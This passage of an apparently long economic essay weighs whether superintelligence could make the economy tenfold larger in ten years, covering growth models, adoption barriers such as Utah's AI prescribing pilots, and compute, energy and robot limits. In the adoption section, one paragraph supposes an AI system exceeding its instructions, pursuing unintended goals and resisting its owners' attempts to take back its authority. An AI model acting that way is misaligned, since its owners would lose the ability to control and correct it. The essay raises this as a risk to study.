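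*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a co-author, 2026) connects the sectors in a single model. Research in one sector raises productivity in others, so better software helps chip designers and better chips help programmers. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. In the model, growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns, even if neither would alone.

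They also ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which AI took over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, the point at which its output becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast AI automates work outside software, and recent progress in software is weak evidence of that.

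Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that estimate, partly because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. They also take seriously the view that institutions matter more for growth than the size of the workforce. Davidson concluded in 2021 that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible because, under the same theory, growth will slow as populations stop growing and the supply of new researchers dries up.

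### A century of great inventions and steady growth

Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived without pushing growth in the richest countries much above 2% a year. It is reasonable to expect the same of AI. Machine computation has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet growth may even have slowed.

The usual reply is that none of these inventions could replace human labour in general. Workers became more productive but remained essential, so higher output still did not increase the supply of labour. On this view, the models predict steady growth for the 20th century, and that growth is weak evidence about an economy in which machines do all the work.

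Aghion and colleagues show that automation can go along with steady growth. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and output grows a steady 2% a year. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and workers keep earning about two-thirds of national income from the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do. The simulation fits the past well, but it also gives a reason to doubt that AI will speed up growth, because AI could take over most tasks and leave growth much as it was.

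In the same model, even an immense improvement in AI's cognitive abilities may have only a modest direct effect on output if physical tasks remain necessary and slow. A large effect would have to come indirectly, from a superintelligence inventing much better ways to do physical work. Laws of nature would still limit those improvements. Power stations, for instance, have little room left to become more efficient.

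There is no sign so far of an explosion in growth. The economist William Nordhaus listed several trends that should appear beforehand, such as faster growth and a rapidly rising share of computers in the capital stock, and found none of them. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 don't change this result. They add that growth statistics would give little warning if AI automates research first. They may be right, but the statistics don't yet support the theory, so the case for it rests on the models and on what AI can do.

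### Growth that accelerates and growth without limit

Some of these models predict infinite output on a particular date, which can't happen. Roodman's curve of world output, for example, reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson lists such predictions among the objections to explosive growth, and a reader might well distrust any model that makes them.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, as in the automated economy with improving machines. In the other, output becomes infinite at a specific date, which can happen once machines do all the research. An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates the second kind. Suppose computers do all the research on faster computers, and their speed first doubles in two years. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and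 so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that an infinite intelligence explosion is much harder to reach than these models imply. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but in reality one AI system has to design and train the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite too, however large the improvements are.

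Some loops can take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it. Others take months, such as improving how a model is trained, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Suppose the shortest useful loop takes three months and improves AI by 20%. Progress would then speed up until AI was improving by a factor of 1.2^4 a year, slightly more than doubling, and stay at that rate until it approached some other limit. He thinks a pattern like this is plausible, with acceleration, then very fast steady growth, then a plateau.

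Ord also shows that no series of measurements could distinguish the two kinds of explosion. Monthly improvements of 10%, 20% and 30% look like the start of a curve that reaches infinity, but growth can keep rising in that way forever and remain finite. He doubts that anyone working on the subject expects infinite growth in reality. An equation can describe the early part of a process well and fail later, as exponential growth does for bacteria in a dish.

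A tenfold rise in output per person is only about 3.3 doublings, so explosive growth that stopped after four doublings would be enough, and output need not approach infinity as it does in the models. The harder question is whether the models would hold for even that long if real factories, power supplies and firms replaced their single variable for capital.

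## Putting AI to work across the economy: adoption and institutional change

Growth models usually assume that a machine which can do a job cheaply enough will do it. But firms, governments and households first have to adopt the machine, reorganise their work around it and give it authority to act. The second premise of the argument for the tenfold claim is that they will. If this takes as long as it did with earlier technologies, Musk's ten-year forecast will be wrong even if superintelligence arrives soon.

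### From capability to embedding

AI could take over prescribing medicines in four steps. The first is capability, when an AI system can choose a suitable treatment about as well as a doctor. The second is access, when doctors and patients can open such a system on a phone. The third is adoption, when a doctor uses it regularly, for instance to get a second opinion. The fourth is embedding, when the system prescribes as part of a clinic's regular work and pharmacists fill its prescriptions.

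Most American doctors use AI, according to a survey by the American Medical Association, but they haven't built it into how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the survey's definition of use includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, and the share is probably higher now. But a doctor who asks for a second opinion still sees every patient, so the clinic can't treat many more people.

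The same gap appears in national figures on work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. That works out to about 25% more done per hour of use. If everyone had used it in every working hour with the same benefit, output would have risen by about 25%. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects that such comparisons rely on a convenient choice of measure. AI tools have also become much better since 2024. Still, a tenfold rise from assistance alone would require the average worker to get ten times as much done.

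### What embedding requires

An AI system has to do the work for no more than a person would cost, counting the cost of mistakes. Suppose a person handles a case for $50 and makes a serious error in one of every 200 cases, while an AI system handles one for $1 and makes a serious error in one of every 100. If each error costs $10,000 to fix, the average cost per case is $100 for the person and $101 for the AI, so the AI saves no money until it becomes more reliable.

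The system also needs legal authority, and somebody has to be liable for its errors. US law hasn't settled who pays when an algorithm misses a tumour, as AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) points out, and the European Union's AI Act puts medical AI under extensive compliance rules. A hospital that can't predict its liability may delay using the system, even if it is better than the hospital's staff.

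Someone must be able to check AI's work. The economist Daron Acemoglu, as summarised by AI Frontiers, distinguishes tasks with a clear measure of success, such as computing a tax return, from tasks such as diagnosing a cough, where it may take a long time to find out whether the answer was right. Checking can also cancel much of the gain. If a person has to check every case, and checking takes a fifth of the time the work used to take, output per person can rise at most fivefold.

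Firms have to reorganise to put AI to work. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in companies, draws on older research showing that most failures come after an organisation has decided to adopt a technology, while it is putting it into practice. A clinic that can prescribe in seconds but books appointments three weeks ahead will hardly treat patients sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck.

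The people who decide whether to adopt a technology must also gain from it. According to *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the technology to replace London Underground drivers, at least in part, has existed for decades, but the drivers still have their jobs and earn close to twice the national median. A clinic that earns a fee per visit loses money if AI makes visits unnecessary. Competition can also use up the gains. If AI lets a resident write a 1,000-page objection to a building plan in five minutes, somebody has to do the work of answering it.

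Customers and voters can resist the use of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, notes that movements for a pause in AI development could slow adoption, however capable the systems are. In health care and teaching, people may also prefer a human for reasons that have little to do with skill.

Finally, a system with authority to act must stay under control. If it exceeds its instructions or pursues a goal its owners did not intend, they have good reason to take its authority away, but they may not be able to. Narayanan and Kapoor think control is not particularly hard, because people can limit the system from outside, for example by restricting what it can access. Russell doubts that current methods would keep systems more capable than people under control. Nobody can settle this yet, because no one has run a superintelligence.

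### Electrification

Electricity is the usual historical comparison for AI adoption. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The building was often heavy and several floors high, and the machines that needed the most power stood closest to the engine. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but at first factory owners who bought an electric motor mostly used it to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory unchanged.

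The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and tools, and engineers and managers who knew how to use them. An owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it. The economic historian Paul David, who described this delay in 1990, dated the effect on American manufacturing productivity to the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station. AI Frontiers also gives 40 years for electrification, and 20 for computerisation. Davidson's longer period, from 1880 to 1950, ends when electrification was close to complete.

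Part of the delay can come from how statisticians measure output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms adopting such a technology first invest heavily in things the statistics mostly miss, such as new procedures and training. If a firm moves 10 of its 100 workers to redesigning how it operates, its measured output per worker falls by about 10%, even though the redesign may be worth a great deal. Later, output rises, and because the earlier investment that made this possible was mostly not counted, productivity looks higher than it is. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

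Large gains from AI may therefore still follow the small ones so far, or they may never come. The history of electricity can't show which will happen. Living standards would have to grow 5.9% a year to rise tenfold in 40 years, or 12.2% a year to do so in 20. Both rates are far above anything rich countries have sustained, but neither amounts to explosive growth.

### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The rates below are for spring 2026 and come from the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

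| Group | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| All firms | 19.8% |
| Firms with 100 to 249 employees | 32% |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 37% |
| Information | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Retail | about 14% |

TechInformed, reporting on a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share of US firms using AI at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 18% around the turn of the year. Older figures are lower but not comparable, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. If the share kept rising by three percentage points every six months, it would take about ten years for four-fifths of firms to use AI. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

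The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers it reaches. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that the 18% of firms using AI had 32% of all employees. The share is higher still when workers report their own use. About 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The two surveys use different questions, but the gap suggests that many people use AI at firms that haven't officially adopted it, and such firms are unlikely to have redesigned their work around it.

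There is less evidence on what adopters gain. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. *Position* (2026), which argues that adoption does not guarantee higher productivity, blames the way organisations use AI as well as its slow spread. Neither finding rules out large gains for individual firms. (Whether AI shows up in national productivity figures is a separate dispute.)

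### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an office that can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the regulator for that field agrees. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The first pilot, run by the company Doctronic, began in October 2025 and covered renewals of prescriptions that a doctor had already written.

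On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the software scores their acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a visit to a dermatologist.

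Oversight loosens in stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The last column below assumes that reviewing a prescription takes a doctor half as long as an ordinary consultation.

| Stage | What doctors review | Doctor time per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription before it goes out, by two doctors | 100 consultations |
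| Next 400 patients | Every prescription, weekly, after it goes out | 50 consultations |
| After that | A monthly sample of at least 10% | 5 consultations |

On this assumption the pilot saves no doctors' time at the start, but by the end one doctor could supervise treatment for 20 times as many patients as they could see in ordinary consultations. But the software has to refer some patients to a doctor, including those with severe acne. If one patient in five needs an ordinary consultation, the multiple falls from 20 to about four. The cases that AI can't handle soon take up more of doctors' time than checking the ones it can.

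To move to lighter review, a pilot of this kind needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors over hundreds of cases, and the AI must have caught every case that the rules require it to refuse. Doctronic's results show that this standard is hard to meet. In the pilot's first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked for the company. Disagreement also doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, since two doctors may disagree with each other.

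Utah left liability with people and companies. A licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, the company must insure itself against errors by its AI, and patients can still sue. After a severe adverse event, every prescription goes back to human review. Public consent was harder to get. Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic, and the state then removed two drugs from the list and tightened the conditions for lighter review. Nolla met the board before starting, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees its reviews.

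Utah has a strong incentive to continue its AI pilots. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's health care providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). But each pilot lasts one year, with at most two one-year extensions, and then the old rule returns unless the legislature or the regulator changes it. The office also demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm. AI will therefore probably take longest to become part of routine care in the treatments where it could save the most lives.

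### A conference preparing for twice as many papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules much faster. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had already tripled in a year, to 60,000. STOC's committee has 99 members, so 1,600 papers would be about 16 per member, compared with eight if a committee that size had handled 800.

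STOC's new rules limit each author to five papers and make the papers public, with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the *Call for Papers* requires every author to be human and responsible for the work. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the paper, and the *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The committee could adopt these rules, which it calls experiments, within one annual cycle because it answers to its own community and needs no change in the law. The rules respond to the fact that AI makes papers much easier to produce, while the number of experts who can judge them stays about the same. Requiring a talk also means that a person has to understand each paper. This keeps the conference a place where researchers learn from each other, but it limits how much AI-written research the conference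 can accept. If AI could do research that no person could explain, STOC would have to drop the requirement or leave the results to be published elsewhere.

### Decades, or much faster

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects of AI will unfold over decades. They do not expect AI progress to stall, but they argue that many obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so better systems cannot remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They accept that new AI products now reach users immediately, but think this has sped up the whole process only slightly, because people and organisations still have to change their habits.

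The review of forecasts also describes the opposing view that a superintelligence, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption. It could learn a firm's procedures on the job and solve installation problems itself. AI Frontiers adds that it could automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approval. If old firms wouldn't change, new firms built around AI, with no old factories to scrap or staff to retrain, could replace them.

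*Position* replies that even very capable AI requires human judgement about when and how to use it. This argument is weaker for superintelligence, which by definition would have better judgement than people in nearly all cognitive work. People would still have the authority to say yes or no.

| Condition | What a superintelligence could do | What others would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and cost | Make fewer errors and charge less | Try it on real cases |
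| Legal authority and liability | Draft the rules and gather evidence | Pass the law or grant the licence |
| Checking | Explain its work, or prove it correct where possible | Decide whose checks to trust |
| Redesign of firms | Plan and run the new organisation | Hand over control, or start a new firm |
| Incentives | Offer compensation to those who lose | Accept it |
| Public consent | Answer objections | Agree |
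| Control | Design safeguards | Test them independently |

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. Musk has since said that each AI model largely builds the next one, which is at least a reason to take the possibility more seriously. Even if AI improved faster, the last column of the table would still be up to other people.

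### Medicine and software

Medicine is heavily regulated, yet Utah allowed AI prescribing, which its law had seemed to rule out, less than two and a half years after the state created its office. A new company now charges less than dermatologists do. That is faster than the history of electricity would suggest, but it happened in one state, for one mild condition, and only because officials chose to allow it. A superintelligence might design better medicines at once, yet doctors would still need months or years to learn whether patients with a chronic disease do better on them. Regulators could run hundreds of pilots side by side, but they would need enough doctors to review them all.

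If superintelligence can speed its own adoption anywhere, it should do so in software. The industry is lightly regulated, with no licence needed to write a program. Automatic tests catch many errors, and unhappy customers can often switch to a competitor. AI is also already strong at programming, and a new firm with a handful of people could plausibly displace a much larger one. Yet in May 2026 only 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software, said they used AI, and about 42% expected to use it within six months.

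Regulation doesn't explain most of the differences in adoption. Banks and insurers are heavily regulated and use AI far more than shops do, probably because more of their work involves handling information. Regulation matters more for embedding AI in a firm's operations. A bank needs no special permission to have AI draft a report, but letting AI decide who gets a loan brings in discrimination law and raises the question of who is responsible for a bad decision.

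New firms can displace old ones only where the law lets them enter the market. An article in The Gradient names housing, energy, transport and health care as sectors where regulation and complex physical work hold back growth, and estimates that together they make up over a third of US GDP. A software company run by AI needs little besides compute, while one that builds houses also needs land, permits, materials and robots. If AI were adopted quickly in software but slowly in these four sectors, old methods would still produce a large part of the economy's output at the end of Musk's ten years.

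## Compute, energy and machines as limits

The third premise of the argument for a tenfold rise is that compute, energy and machines can grow enough to do all the work. Even a software company run by AI, which can do without land and robots, needs compute, which depends on factories and power stations. The growth needed depends on how much work each chip can do.

### From chips to workers

An AI system uses chip time whenever it works, so the supply of AI work is

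hours of AI work = hours of chip time / chip time per hour of work

Researchers count chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same computing power. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had more than 15 million in January 2026. These chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of 3.3-fold a year, while a later estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is 2.6-fold. At those rates the stock would be between 36 and 45 million in December 2026. The example below uses 40 million.

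Chip time per hour of work is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and compares them with the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* estimated that half an hour of H100 time does an hour of expert work, on tasks that models could already do. At that rate, 40 million chips supply 80 million hours of expert work every hour. Chips can run all 168 hours of the week, while most people work about 40, so this equals about 340 million full-time experts. Milkweed estimates that the world has roughly 1 billion knowledge workers.

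A harder task gives a much smaller number. Anthropic ran an experiment in which AI systems did safety research, and *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost at about $22 per hour of work. The podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* puts the rent for a one-gigawatt data centre at $10 to $13 billion a year. A gigawatt powers about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, so an hour on one H100 equivalent costs at most $1, and $22 buys at least 22 hours, which is 44 times Milkweed's figure. This estimate is probably too high, because the $22 seems to be based on customer prices, which include Anthropic's profit margin.

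| Basis of the estimate | AI workers running at once | Equivalent full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million H100 equivalents, 0.5 chip hours per hour of work | 80 million | 340 million |
| The same chips, 22 chip hours per hour of work | 1.8 million | 8 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate from the memory shipped through 2027 | 33–171 million | 140–720 million |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* and covers the most capable models. Billions of copies of efficient open models could run on the same memory. All three rows assume that every chip does this work, although many are used to train new models or run chatbots.

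They also assume that the AI can do the job. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. No one knows how much compute a superintelligence would use. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that one leading company would run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. But that figure depends on large efficiency gains that the forecast predicted AI would make first.

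If the tenfold claim requires ten AI workers for each of today's knowledge workers, it requires 10 billion full-time equivalents. Running them would take about 1.2 billion H100 equivalents at Milkweed's rate, which is 30 times the present stock. At the higher rate it would take 52 billion, or 1,300 times the present stock. If the stock kept tripling every year, it would reach the lower figure in about three years and the higher one in six to seven.

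### Falling costs and growing demand

The compute needed for a given task is falling quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the score.

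Better hardware accounts for only a small part of this. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. Better software and smaller models probably account for most of the rest. If they cut the chip time needed for a task about ninefold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the supply of AI work at a fixed level of difficulty grows more than 20-fold a year.

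Demand has grown fast too, partly because people give AI harder and longer jobs. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, AI agents used 14 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in February, while people's own use grew 2.8-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These figures cover one platform, and more than 85% of the agents' tokens were text that the model had already read and stored. Rereading stored text takes little computation, but the text has to stay in memory.

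Memory therefore matters more for agents than raw computing speed. Epoch AI estimates that the number of agents the world's chips can serve at once grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their total computing speed grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives two reasons for caution. In a test with one model, the GB300 chip achieved only about half the calculated output. Growth will also probably slow, because the GB300 serves eight times as many agents as the older H200, while its successor will serve only 2.2 times as many as the GB300.

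The length of each request makes a similar difference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips in use in late 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, a 40-fold range that depends only on how much text the model must keep in context.

### Chips, memory and money

A leading AI chip combines a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that joins them. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer for phones and laptops, but they would need new factories to make more of the memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components in the last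 quarter of 2025.

The shortage affects other buyers too. Memory makers put AI data centres first, according to Tom's Hardware, and people who want a new PC have to bid against AI companies for what is left. If that raises the price of a computer, the growth of AI makes the person buying it slightly poorer.

Memory makers are building new plants, but not quickly enough to end the memory shortage soon. According to Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory*, Micron expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and 2028, with customers paying more than in 2026, and Samsung also expects 2027 to be worse than 2026. The chip analyst Dylan Patel argues in his podcast interview that by 2030 the main constraint will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

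Money could become the limit before compute, energy or machines do. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend about $600 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI capital spending close to $1 trillion a year. Investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP in the year or so to early 2026. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the amount each dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, spending has to grow 2.2-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, annual spending would reach $23 trillion in four years, or 18% of today's world GDP.

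The present pace therefore can't last long unless AI makes the economy much bigger. Epoch AI's growth model GATE includes this trade-off. In the meantime, the largest AI companies can keep growing by taking a bigger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year.

### Data centres, electricity and copper

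Ten AI workers for every knowledge worker would need about 0.8 terawatts of electricity at Milkweed's rate, assuming today's power use per chip. That is nearly a quarter of the roughly 3.5 terawatts the world generates on average. At the rate implied by Anthropic's experiment, the same workforce would need ten times the electricity the world now produces. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion for smaller numbers of AI workers. Energy is not an immediate bottleneck at modest levels of AI use, but it could become one if AI quickly did as much work as half the world's labour force.

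Patel doesn't expect power to hold back AI in the United States, but local opposition has already stopped some data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 US projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled in three years. The $85 billion is a small fraction of what the four largest companies spend in one year, but each cancellation shows other towns that they can refuse.

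Power lines, transformers and motors all need copper. Mines produce roughly 23 million tonnes a year, and a new one often takes more than a decade to open. An economy ten times as large, using the same amount of copper per unit of output, would need about 230 million tonnes a year and would use up known reserves, a little under a billion tonnes, in just over four years.

This overstates the problem, because reserves include only ore that companies have found and can mine profitably. Higher prices would add to them, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. The argument is stronger on cost than on timing, because new mines take years to open even when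 prices rise.

### Research when compute doesn't grow

If software keeps improving, the world might need far fewer chips. Whether AI researchers could improve it quickly with the chips they already have depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how easily one input can stand in for another. Suppose research effort *F* combines compute *K* and the work of researchers *L* with equal weights:

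*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both start at 1. AI then multiplies the researchers' work by 100 while compute stays the same.

| σ | Research effort afterwards | Highest possible, with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.89 | 7 | about 330 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is above 1, better ideas and more careful planning make up for missing experiments. Progress then accelerates on its own if *r*, the return to research effort in the feedback loop described earlier, is also above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the amount of compute limits research effort. Software progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as research advanced, and in that case human researchers would already be enough to cause an explosion.

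Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They asked how much the companies increased compute per employee as compute got cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

Their first specification counts research compute directly. Compute per employee rose about 2.6% for every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute, so σ is 2.58 and compute and employees substitute easily for each other. The second specification counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is below the theoretical minimum of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

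The results differ because the largest models grew so much. If a company gets ten times as much compute and its largest model also becomes ten times bigger, its research input rises tenfold in the first specification and stays the same in the second. Compute became cheaper over the decade, but a large experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than pay. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which means they were buying more of something that had become cheaper in the first specification, but paying more for something they couldn't do without in the second.

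Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions differ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about research compute, the most important number here. In the first estimate, σ fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe this as much the same result. That is true for a hundredfold increase in researchers, but the lower σ puts a ceiling on growth, and their main estimate does not.

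*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, approaches the question from a different direction. It asks how much more productive AI research has to become with each small improvement in AI for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The condition is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

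The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the last term at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle term must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A one-point gain on the index, such as the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

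The actual gain looks smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would take a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

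They add two reasons why it might not help the wider economy much. First, many recent improvements to algorithms work best on very large models, so a lab with new algorithms but no new chips might be unable to use them. Labs may also have looked for such algorithms because they expected more chips. Second, AI could get much better at work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without getting much better at the messier jobs that make up most of the economy.

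### Robots and the factories that make them

Automating physical work takes robots as well as compute. Musk's forecast would require something like 12 billion robots, even if each produced as much as the average American. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). They considered a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand is suddenly almost unlimited.

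| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Yearly rate plausible by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The doubling time of humanoid robot output is a poor guide to the future, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. A factory takes about six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The current world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other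 industry used any reducers.

Labour to build the factories is a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Wars show how quickly output can rise when money is not a constraint. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, but synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry.

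If humanoid output reached 10 million in 2030 and doubled every year after that, the total built by the end of 2036 would be about 1.3 billion, roughly a tenth of what Musk's forecast seems to need. The total would pass 12 billion around 2040. Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary human engineers and workers would run everything. Robots that build robots would speed this up, but only after the first few waves of production.

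### How fast an automated industry could double

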